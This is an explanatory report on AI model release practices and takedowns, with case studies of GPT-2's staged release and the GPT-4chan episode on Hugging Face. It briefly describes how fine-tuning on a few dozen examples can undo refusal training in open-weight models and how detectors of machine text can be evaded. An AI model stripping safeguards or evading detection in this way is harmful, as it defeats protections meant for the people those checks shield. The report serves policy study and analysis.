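# Releasing AI models responsibly, and what a takedown achieves once copies have spread

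## What it means to release a model and to take one down

Releasing an AI model means letting other people use it, study it, modify it or build it into their own products. A developer can offer the model through a chat window on its own website, publish its files for anyone to copy, or choose one of several arrangements in between. In a takedown, the developer, the company that stores the files, or somebody with a legal claim partly reverses the release by removing the model from a place where the public could reach it. Since 2019, developers and websites have taken down language models, image generators and the datasets behind them, often after other people had made copies. How much a takedown can achieve depends mostly on what the developer released.

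### What a model consists of

A trained model is one or a few files of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples, and afterwards they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the model also requires a little code that describes how the numbers connect and, for a language model, a table for cutting text into pieces. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, whereas developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to produce.

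A developer can release more than the weights, and decides about each piece separately. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted these pieces into three overlapping groups: access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyze its risks (documentation, evaluation results, information about the training data), and components that help them rebuild it, such as the training code and its settings.

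Most people use a hosted model and never handle its weights. The model runs on servers that its developer controls or licenses, and people reach it through a website or an API, a programming interface that lets their own software send requests. The developer can log each request, filter it, limit how many a customer sends and close the account. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the result normally stays on the developer's servers.

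Someone with the weights can do things that an API user cannot. They can run the model privately, so that no request leaves their machine, which is useful to a hospital with patient records but also to a fraudster. They can fine-tune the model, compress it, merge it with another model, or delete the content filter packaged with it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection here, because with current methods a few dozen training examples can undo it in minutes, according to the UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. They can also pass on the files, modified or not. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and republish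 the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

Hardware limits who can run a released model. The largest models need more computing power than a household has, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Small models need less computing power, and compression reduces the requirement further.

### From fully closed to fully open

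Solaiman works at Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a website where people publish and download models). She arranged the release options along a gradient of six steps, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Imagen, Google's image generator |
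| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period, with time to look for harm | GPT-2, OpenAI's language model |
| Hosted | Use through a website or application | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2 |
| Downloadable | The weights, while the developer withholds other components | OPT-175B, Meta's language model |
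| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, a language model by the research community BigScience |

The categories on this scale overlap, and models can move between them. Staged release describes how access changes over time. Solaiman placed GPT-2 by its original release, but it later became downloadable. Gating, where only approved people get access, can apply to a hosted model or to a download. She counted it as a barrier for downloads but judged it unreliable, since an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague. A model can also become more open without its developer's consent. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

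From the fifth step onward a model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download the weights. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which came out of an expert meeting convened by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that open-source software needs a license permitting nearly any use, change and redistribution. Many open-weight models, including Meta's Llama models, have narrower licenses. The paper adds that a programmer can read open-source code and work out what it will do, but nobody can yet do this with a model's weights.

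Researchers disagree about what counts as a fully open release. Solaiman put BLOOM at the fully open end because BigScience had published all its components, while Bengio and colleagues place it one step short because its license restricts use. The license has limited effect on a takedown, since copies of the weights still run when their use is forbidden. The other components can matter more. If the training data and code are also public, a group with enough computing power could train a close equivalent even after every copy of the weights had disappeared.

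### Who can remove what

A developer withdraws a model by deleting its page on a hub or making the page private. New visitors can then no longer get the files or documentation from the official source. Copies that people have already downloaded remain, as do mirrors, which are copies of the same files that someone else has published at another address. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks withdrawal is worth doing because halting downloads can slow a model's spread. It also suggests publishing a safer replacement so that the old model falls out of use sooner. Both ideas are plausible, but the institute's post gives no figures for either.

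**The host deletes a page.** A hub can act against the developer's wishes and can remove more than the developer can, including mirrors and derivatives on its own site. (A derivative is a new file made from released weights, such as a compressed or further-trained version.) Bengio and colleagues mention terms of service that let a host remove models modified for harmful purposes. A host has no power over other hubs, file-sharing networks or private disks. It also has to recognize a derivative on its own site before it can remove it, and uploaders do not help much. Tse and colleagues report that the use restrictions on an original often fail to carry over when someone uploads a modified version.

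**A rights holder sends a legal notice.** This might be a company that claims the weights or an author whose text is in a dataset. In the United States, copyright notices to hosts generally follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The notice must identify the material and its location, and a host that removes the material promptly keeps its protection from liability. Hosts therefore have a reason to act even when their own rules allow the model. But each notice covers only the locations it lists, and it works only if the recipient has reason to fear the law behind it. A notice can't list a copy on someone's disk at home, because that copy has no public address.

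**A provider switches off a hosted service.** Where the weights have never left the provider's servers, this is the only complete removal of the four. Every user loses the model at the same moment, including those who relied on it for legitimate work. The provider can also cut off a single customer. Switching off the service doesn't remove the answers users have saved, or other models that people have trained to imitate those answers, a technique called distillation. Stolen weights would also remain in use, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft up to December 2025. If the weights are public, customers can move to another company that runs the same files.

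### Existence, ease and support

After a takedown, a model can therefore be "still available" in three separate senses. Existence means people can still get a copy somewhere. Ease means an ordinary user can find a copy and has reason to trust it. Support means software and services still carry the model, so it keeps working in the programs people use.

In a hypothetical case, a small laboratory publishes a language model called Sandmartin on a hub. In six weeks, 3,000 people download it, two of them put up mirrors, and a hobbyist publishes a compressed version for laptops. A popular chat program lists Sandmartin in its menu and fetches the files from the laboratory's page. Then the laboratory discovers that the model writes convincing fraudulent emails, and deletes the page.

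Sandmartin still exists in thousands of private copies and two public ones, but it is now harder to find and trust. Before the deletion, a search led to the official page. Now it leads to a dead link and two unknown accounts, either of which might have altered the weights or added malicious code. An experienced user can sort this out in ten minutes, but a casual one may well pick a different model. Support also declines. The chat program's menu entry for the model returns an error, and the program's makers remove it because they do not want to send their users to a stranger's mirror. A year later, a new version of the program can no longer read Sandmartin's file format, and no one updates the files.

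If the makers of the chat program had pointed the menu to one of the mirrors, support would have returned within an afternoon. The laboratory controls only its own page, so how much a takedown reduces ease and support depends on what other people decide to do.

How much such a fall helps depends on the harm. If one determined and competent person can cause it, the takedown comes too late, because copies still exist. If the harm grows with the number of casual users, as with fake nude pictures of classmates, removing the link and the menu entry may prevent a good deal of it. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call removal by a host "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users" but concede that motivated actors can still get copies. Their evidence for the barrier is thin, however. Their only reference is the Hugging Face page of a single model, GPT-4chan, and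 such a page can show that a host blocked a model but not how many people gave up looking for it.

### What a file hash can identify

Mirrors are troublesome partly because one 14-gigabyte file looks much like another. A hash can identify exact copies. A hash function computes a short string from a file of any length. SHA-256, a very common one, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same string, and changing a single bit yields a completely different one. There are about 10 to the power of 77 possible strings, so in practice two different files will never share one.

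If the laboratory had published the hash of each Sandmartin file, and somebody had saved the list, anyone could download the files from a mirror, compute their hashes and compare. A match would prove that the files are the originals, whoever runs the mirror, which would restore some of the ease of getting a copy one can trust. Hashes can also help enforce a takedown, because a hub can keep a list of the hashes of removed files and block anyone who tries to upload them again.

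The same property makes a hash useless for identifying derivatives. The hobbyist's compressed version stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. It behaves much like the original but has a different hash. A fine-tuned version also has a different hash, as does one in which the uploader has changed a single weight to get past the hub's list. A failed match shows only that the file is different, not whether it was harmlessly compressed or sabotaged.

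Researchers trace a model's derivatives by examining their weights. One method infers which base model a model descends from, and another uses a watermark, a hidden pattern placed in the weights and meant to survive later changes. Tse and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute agree that a person can defeat both methods with some effort. The institute compares the methods to fingerprints in criminal forensics, which are useful but not certain, and thinks the main obstacle is getting model hubs to build them in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as a research priority, which suggests that hubs do not yet have a dependable one.

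### In what sense release is irreversible

Almost everyone who writes about open weights calls their release irreversible, a word that can suggest too much. Bengio and colleagues claim that nobody can recall published weights: "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies." They also claim that the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Products built on the flawed version keep the flaw until their makers choose to update.

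Both claims concern the developer's power over copies that other people hold, so they apply only if such copies exist. Bengio and colleagues include this condition when they write that a motivated person can still obtain the model "if the model has been downloaded and rehosted elsewhere or stored locally." An obscure model that nobody saved can disappear with its page. The claims also don't imply that every copy lasts forever, or that removal has no effect on ease of access or support. But once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer guarantee that use of the model will end, or find out whether it has, because the developer can't monitor private copies.

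Tse and colleagues describe release as "one-directional" for this reason. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. This asymmetry favors waiting when the risks are unclear, though researchers and small companies go without the model in the meantime. It also means that the hard work comes before publication, when a developer can still test what a hostile user might do with the weights and estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. Tse and colleagues offer no way to recall a model that proves unacceptably dangerous only after release. They turn instead to the hubs and to the companies that run the model for others, which can still check who their users are and monitor what those users do.

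## GPT-2, 2019: publishing a language model in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version of it. AI researchers normally put a new model's code and weights online along with the paper describing it, so that others could check the results and build on them. Over the next nine months OpenAI released three larger versions, ending with the full model, and between releases it studied how people might misuse them. It could not take back a version once it was released, so what it learned could affect only the releases still to come.

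### The fear and the plan

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. On well-covered subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed possible abuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, spam and phishing. People were already doing all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program could do it "at scale" for very little money. The post doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which later became associated with GPT-2. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision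 was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

In May OpenAI began calling this approach "staged release". It had four steps:

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
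| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model-sharing contract that other laboratories could reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

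OpenAI justified the May release by marginal risk, although it did not use the term. It argued that many groups could already train a model as capable as the second one, so publishing it would add little to what they could do. OpenAI also considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would publish an equivalent, and the demand for legitimate uses. The post gives no threshold for any of these factors, so outsiders could not have predicted from it which finding would stop the next release.

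OpenAI gave four universities early access to the larger models under a contract that ruled out commercial use. Researchers at Cornell studied whether people believed the output, and a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. University of Oregon researchers examined the model's biases, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked on fine-tuned versions. The fullest account of the work is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which OpenAI staff wrote with several of these partners. The evidence on GPT-2's dangers therefore comes largely from OpenAI and from researchers it chose.

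### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell ran surveys in which people read news articles and judged whether they were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, as OpenAI reported in August. To imitate a disinformation operation, a person had generated the samples and picked which ones to show, so the 72% reflects GPT-2's output after human selection. Without that selection, the figure would presumably have been lower.

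OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It published the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

For the final decision, the Cornell researchers compared the model sizes using a credibility score out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each model is about twice as large as the one before, but the first doubling raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI gave the small gain from the second doubling as a reason to publish the full model in November. This was sound reasoning about marginal risk, because anyone who wanted to write fake news with GPT-2 could already use the 774-million-parameter model, published in August.

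Readers' scores also only partly addressed the original fear, because a score for one article doesn't show how cheaply somebody could produce ten thousand, or whether those would change anyone's mind.

The Middlebury researchers tested a more specific abuse by fine-tuning GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models produced propaganda for each position, which showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same. OpenAI watched for misuse to try to learn whether any group wanted to.

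### How well detectors worked

If software could reliably recognize GPT-2's writing, websites could filter it and the danger would shrink. Solaiman and colleagues first tried a simple statistical classifier that looks at which words and pairs of words a text contains. Guessing would have been right half the time. The classifier was right 88% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest. When the model could choose only among the 40 most likely next words, a common setting that makes the text more predictable, accuracy rose to 97% on the smallest model and 93% on the largest, which was the hardest to detect in both settings.

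OpenAI then built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from human web pages. The detector identified about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. If a forum received 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 posts by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag nearly all the machine-written posts and about ten by people.

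Someone trying to avoid detection could lower the detector's accuracy further by fine-tuning the model or changing how it picks words. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help other researchers, and conceded that it would also help adversaries practice evading it. It recommended combining detection software with human judgment and data about where a text came from. By the time the full model came out, the nine months of staged release had produced a measurement of the problem and a better detection tool, but no defense that OpenAI considered sufficient.

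### Looking for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible abusers into three groups: people with little skill or money, people able to program a malicious product, and well-funded groups, often backed by a state, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats. OpenAI monitored public forums where people in the first group might talk. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no actual misuse, and the people discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning. The talk had died down by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably drawn some attention to the abuses it described.

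In November OpenAI said its monitoring had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or incidents. It also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This matters most for state-backed groups, which are unlikely to discuss their plans on a public forum.

### Other people build the model

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He put it at about $50,000 in rented computing for a group that wanted to finish in a month, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. A group willing to train for ten months could buy its own hardware for around $20,000. He expected a successful replication to take at least a couple of months.

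Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person to announce a replication of GPT-2 1.5B. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described spending about 200 hours on the work, mostly in April and May, having never used this type of model before. Google gave him the main computing power free through a program for researchers, and he spent €600 to €800 of his own money on the rest. In early June he said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

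A week after setting out his case for release, Leahy announced that he would hold the model back. By then he knew that it was much weaker than he had thought. With OpenAI's help, he had measured its perplexity, the uncertainty in a model's next-word predictions (a perplexity of 9 is like choosing among nine equally likely words). On the standard LAMBADA test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47. In his *Addendum*, Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still feared that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model, and thought publishing it would undermine his message. His failure suggests that withholding the training code had some effect, since he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI but differences in his settings spoiled the result. However, he believed that he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

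Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded in August. They too had no experience with language models. In place of the missing training code, they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which they found needed few changes. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, as OpenAI's paper described. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, puts the value of the computing at about $50,000, the same figure Howard gave. Google again supplied the computing. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

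The graduate students who recreated GPT-2 published the weights and a page where anyone could try the model in a browser. They argued that their efforts were "not unique", so an interested party could do the same in private, and that large language models were the best available means of recognizing text from other large language models. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they also wanted to show that such work didn't take a wealthy, elite laboratory full of PhDs. The AI Vulnerability Database, a catalog of failures in AI systems, later recorded the episode as a separate case (AVID, 2023), inferring that a capable bad actor could have built the model before OpenAI released it.

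By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Most of the groups did not publish. OpenAI's secrecy had lasted about six months for ordinary users, who needed a model they could download and could now get a close equivalent from Brown. It may have ended sooner for a group with $50,000 and enough time. OpenAI controlled its own files, but its paper described the method, the data was on the web, and another laboratory had provided usable code. Withholding a model in these conditions delays others, and the length of the delay depends on the cost of building another one.

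That cost kept falling. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI, reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In 2026 he reported training a model of the same grade for about $72, compared with an estimated $43,000 for the original, according to figures relayed by gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). He compared GPT-2 to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that beginners practice on. Even if OpenAI deleted every official copy of GPT-2, a student could train a replacement over a weekend.

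### Whether withholding was justified

Many academic researchers disliked the decision from the start. Howard reported complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special, mainly a larger version of an earlier model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. OpenAI's caution set off what IEEE Spectrum calls an overblown reaction in the press, which gave the complaint about hype some support. Others compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. The magazine *The Gradient* published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which questioned the Photoshop comparison and the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

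Howard agreed with critics that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic advance, but he thought their complaint missed the point because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step. He had warned about such models before, but few people took him seriously until they saw one.

The findings suggest that OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger, though they don't show by how much. Nine months of monitoring found no misuse, but the full model became public only at the end of that period, so the monitoring covered weaker versions. The Cornell scores are better evidence because they compare the full model with one that people had already been using for over two months, and the difference was small. They are stronger evidence against the last stage of the delay than against the first. In February nobody had measured any of this, and OpenAI had said that it might be wrong.

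Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, revisited it five years later in an essay summarized by Willison (2024). He concluded that people can correctly predict what AI will be used for but be badly wrong about when. He found it particularly problematic to justify present policy with imagined future risks, and warned that governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor AI's effects on society.

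The complaint that OpenAI shut researchers out holds up better. Howard pointed out that a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could afford to build its own model, whereas small organizations that wanted to study or resist such a campaign could not. OpenAI's later results partly support him, because detectors became more accurate and more robust when OpenAI trained them on text from larger models. Outsiders had no large set of such text until May, when the sample outputs partly met that need. Four universities also had the model itself. But the Brown group wrote to the GPT-2 researchers several times about technical details without success. Howard could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model, because he thought publishing would bring malicious use sooner and withholding would leave fewer defenses.

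OpenAI's defenders could reply that GPT-2 was practice for releasing a dangerous model. A laboratory that has never delayed a release, negotiated access with outsiders or asked its competitors to wait will do these things badly when it has to. OpenAI's conduct in November fits this account. Other organizations had by then released larger models, so withholding the full GPT-2 protected very little, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

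Staged release had some success as a practice, with Hugging Face and the makers of Grover adopting similar restraint. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, citing the sizes that others had made public. But OpenAI often didn't know whom to contact at another organization about an unreleased model, or how to discuss one without giving away secrets. Solaiman and colleagues recommended building channels for these discussions, along with ways for outside groups to share the work of analyzing risks.

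Wider publication norms in AI research changed little. For his Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. He found "some minor successes" in changing how researchers share their work, but slow progress overall and resistance from both researchers and the institutions around them. One reason he gives is that conferences and careers reward publication, and the field treats a trained model as part of a scientific result, to be shared like data, even though anyone who downloads it can also put it to use. Staged release depended on researchers voluntarily giving up some of that reward, and one unwilling group was enough to end the delay for everyone.

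OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access through an API. Since then, developers have used staged release mostly for hosted models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. With a hosted model, they can also reverse a step that goes wrong.

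## GPT-4chan, 2022: researchers try to write norms and to enforce one

By the spring of 2022, developers of large language models still had no common practice for releasing them. Meta, BigScience and the research collective EleutherAI published weights, OpenAI sold access through an API, Microsoft offered an API to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, posted by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues on 17 May, proposed a review board to help developers decide which outside researchers should get access to what. On 3 June a YouTuber published a language model he had trained on hate speech, and two of the proposal's four authors organized a public condemnation.

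### A review board without the power to compel

Liang and colleagues gave two reasons why developers of foundation models, large models that other people adapt to many tasks, should not each set release policy alone. A single careless release could do significant harm to society. And because nobody yet knew how severe the risks were, developers would do better to share what they learned than to rediscover the same harms separately. They wanted developers to widen access in steps, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but with conditions for each step, such as a waiting period and a safety standard the model had to meet.

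The board would consider one request at a time. A developer would first announce which models it could offer and which research it thought most urgent. A researcher would reply with a two- or three-page proposal covering the study's purpose, the access and computing it needed, and the harm it might do. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance and its plan for managing ethical risks. They could question the researcher and negotiate over access, so somebody who had asked for the weights might settle for an API. The board's chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request. Liang and colleagues expected general norms to emerge from these decisions over time, much as case law does.

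The developer would still make the final decision, and the only penalty for going against the board's recommendation would be that the wider community would know. Participation would also be voluntary. Liang and colleagues hoped to attract developers with advice, help from outside researchers and relief from sole responsibility for setting release standards. They modeled the board partly on the ethics review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and on Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which examines research proposals. The conference can refuse a paper and the Stanford panel can hold up a grant, but the board would have had nothing of its own to withhold.

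No such board appears to have started work. When Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023, it judged the applications itself. The design probably relied too much on the companies' goodwill, since they would have had to volunteer for criticism of decisions they could already make in private.

### A model that needed nobody's permission

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a language model called GPT-J. He did not have to ask any developer for access, because EleutherAI had published the model's weights. He trained it on about 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan and a center of racism and conspiracy theories. The posts covered three and a half years, and academics had already collected and published them as a dataset.

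Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without telling users it was a program. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, reported that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, or about one every six seconds, and produced roughly a tenth of everything on the board. Users started threads to work out who was behind the posts, and their guesses included a government agent and a team of people. Empty posts revealed the bots. Real users often post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not add a picture. After Kilcher stopped the bots, people on the board kept accusing each other of being bots.

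Kilcher presented all this as a prank in a video subtitled "This is the worst AI ever", and put the weights on Hugging Face. He warned there that the model was "quite vile" but also claimed a scientific result. GPT-4chan scored better than GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Kilcher conceded that this might reveal more about the test than about the model.

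The review board would not have stopped Kilcher. Liang and colleagues had limited it to developers giving researchers access to their own models, and had explicitly excluded deployment to the public. Kilcher was adapting a model that anyone could download, so he did not need to apply for access.

### From a disabled demo to a full block

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of how hubs handle problematic models, Gorwa and Veale (2023) reconstructed the company's response from its public discussion pages. At first, visitors could download GPT-4chan with one click or try it in a "playground" on the site. A graduate student tested it there four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

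Three days after the model went online, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion. He called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" but did not remove the model. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the company's conditions were that the documentation and video warn clearly about the model and that the playground be turned off. Delangue thought the field could learn from testing a model trained on 4chan data. He also admitted on the model's Hugging Face page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, that the company was "just scratching the surface" of ethics review.

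On 7 June Delangue announced that his engineers had rushed out a first version of a gate that limited who could download the files. By then people had downloaded the model about 1,500 times, according to a tweet that Mellor reproduced. Soon afterwards Hugging Face disabled access altogether, according to an article in The Gradient that month. The sequence took little more than a week, and the company built the gate, its second step, while the argument was going on.

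The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge described a proposal for stricter access controls, borrowed from medical research, in which applicants would register, describe their study and sign an agreement on how they would use the data. A researcher at the AI company Cohere wanted the weights removed because people had already downloaded them over a thousand times. That is an odd reason, since removal couldn't affect those copies, though it could still prevent more downloads.

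Hugging Face chose to remove GPT-4chan. In the thread *Conditions for availability*, its staff explained that they had found no license or gate that would "ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes." No gate can ensure that, so applying this standard evenly would rule out gated downloads of any model with a serious potential for misuse. The company did not apply it evenly, and GPT-J, the model GPT-4chan was built from, remained available. Presumably the company treated GPT-4chan differently because it produced abuse by default and its maker had just demonstrated how to use it.

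### The condemnation and Kilcher's reply

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent or any oversight. She pointed out that the forum's users included many minors, as well as members of the groups the bots insulted. Kilcher replied that he had twice asked her for "an actual, concrete instance of 'harm'" and had received none. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, answered that the bots had obviously amplified the forum's echo chamber and could have pushed somebody over the edge.

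Kilcher had a point about the evidence, since nobody identified a person the bots had harmed, and /pol/ was full of similar material before they arrived. But his demand for evidence of harm was hard to meet, because the users were anonymous and he had arranged no way to follow up with them. It also didn't answer Oakden-Rayner's main objection. Research ethics requires consent in advance because the experimenter can't know the outcome, so an experiment can be wrong even if it hurts nobody.

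Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who had co-written the review-board proposal, then circulated an open letter. They acknowledged that the field lacked norms for releasing language models but argued that researchers should still condemn clearly irresponsible practice. They said someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it, but that posting its output deceptively on a forum was unreasonable by any test. By 5 July the letter had 360 signatures, including those of the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, staff at DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and two researchers who had helped create the dataset Kilcher used. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected that a mass letter against a single independent researcher looked like a mob with pitchforks.

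The letter was mainly about the bots. People who disagreed about open weights could sign it, since hardly anyone defends deceiving thousands of strangers to make a video. It gave no rule for when a researcher may publish a model that writes hate speech, which was the decision Hugging Face had to make.

### What each sanction could reach

No law prohibited what Kilcher had done, which left three ways to enforce a norm against it: his critics could damage his reputation, a conference could reject his work, or the host could remove his files.

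A bad reputation does the most harm to people who need their critics' approval for a job, a grant or a favorable review. Kilcher was chief technology officer of DeepJudge and had his own YouTube audience, which the controversy may well have enlarged. The condemnation did not exclude him from the field. In April 2025 his Hugging Face profile still listed him as a member of several research groups, including OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. The letter may have had more effect on others, such as a doctoral student considering a similar stunt, but nobody has measured that.

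Conference ethics review did not apply to Kilcher because he published a video and a set of files instead of submitting a paper. Even when researchers do submit a paper, they may have put the weights online months before the review.

Of the three, only the host could take something away from him. Its terms of service already let it remove content at its sole discretion, so it didn't need an agreed norm. This made enforcement quick, but a few employees settled the question while the wider field was still arguing about it.

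### Whether copies remained

The block didn't remove GPT-4chan from circulation. Users in Hugging Face's thread mentioned backups on archive.org and torrents, which let people download files from each other's computers. One user posted MD5 hashes for two versions of the weights, stored at 32 and 16 bits per number. Anyone who found the thread could look for a copy and check it against the hashes, although MD5 is older than SHA-256 and has known weaknesses.

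Hugging Face had suggested that Kilcher keep the page public so that people could still read the discussions, and was still listing it in 2025. The official page for the blocked model therefore preserved clues to where the copies were. Those copies may no longer work, because a torrent stops working when the last person sharing it goes offline. There is no count of how many people used them.

The block made access harder for casual users, such as viewers arriving from YouTube, who could no longer try the model in a browser or download it with a click. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) stressed how little technical knowledge people had needed to get the model and produce more text of this kind. After the block, they had to find a backup and set up the software themselves, or repeat the fine-tuning with GPT-J and the public dataset. That probably deterred many people who were only curious. The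 block did not affect the 30,000 posts, because Kilcher had made them before he published the weights, and they ended when he switched off the bots.

### Hugging Face writes its rules

Hugging Face had launched its hub without public terms of service. Its first terms, dated 31 May 2021, banned misleading or unlawful content and let the company remove anything it had "a concern" about. After GPT-4chan, the company wrote a content policy, published in August 2022, with guidelines for comments and other "human" content. For models and datasets, which it called "technical" content, it offered only a public discussion with no stated criteria. So two months after blocking GPT-4chan, the company still had no written standard that would have let anyone predict the block.

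A revision in June 2023 applied one set of rules to everything on the site. Restricted content included hate speech, harassment, sexual material made without the consent of the people shown, and anything that broke "an applicable License". In less clear cases, staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

Gorwa and Veale point out that a host can judge a model by what its maker intended, by what people have actually done with it, or by what they could do with it. Intention is the easiest to check, because the documentation usually states it. Potential use is much harder, since one language model can serve thousands of purposes. Hugging Face's new list mixed these tests. Some entries covered content "designed" or "created for" a purpose, while others covered content that "harms others". GPT-4chan could have been blocked under any of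 the three tests, but the company had cited potential use as its reason.

By 2023 the emergency gate had also become a standard feature, and a developer could require visitors to accept a license and share their contact details before downloading. StarCoder, a model for writing computer code, had such a gate. A gate makes the license easier to enforce, because courts generally give more weight to terms that a user has actively accepted. The developer can also see who has downloaded the files.

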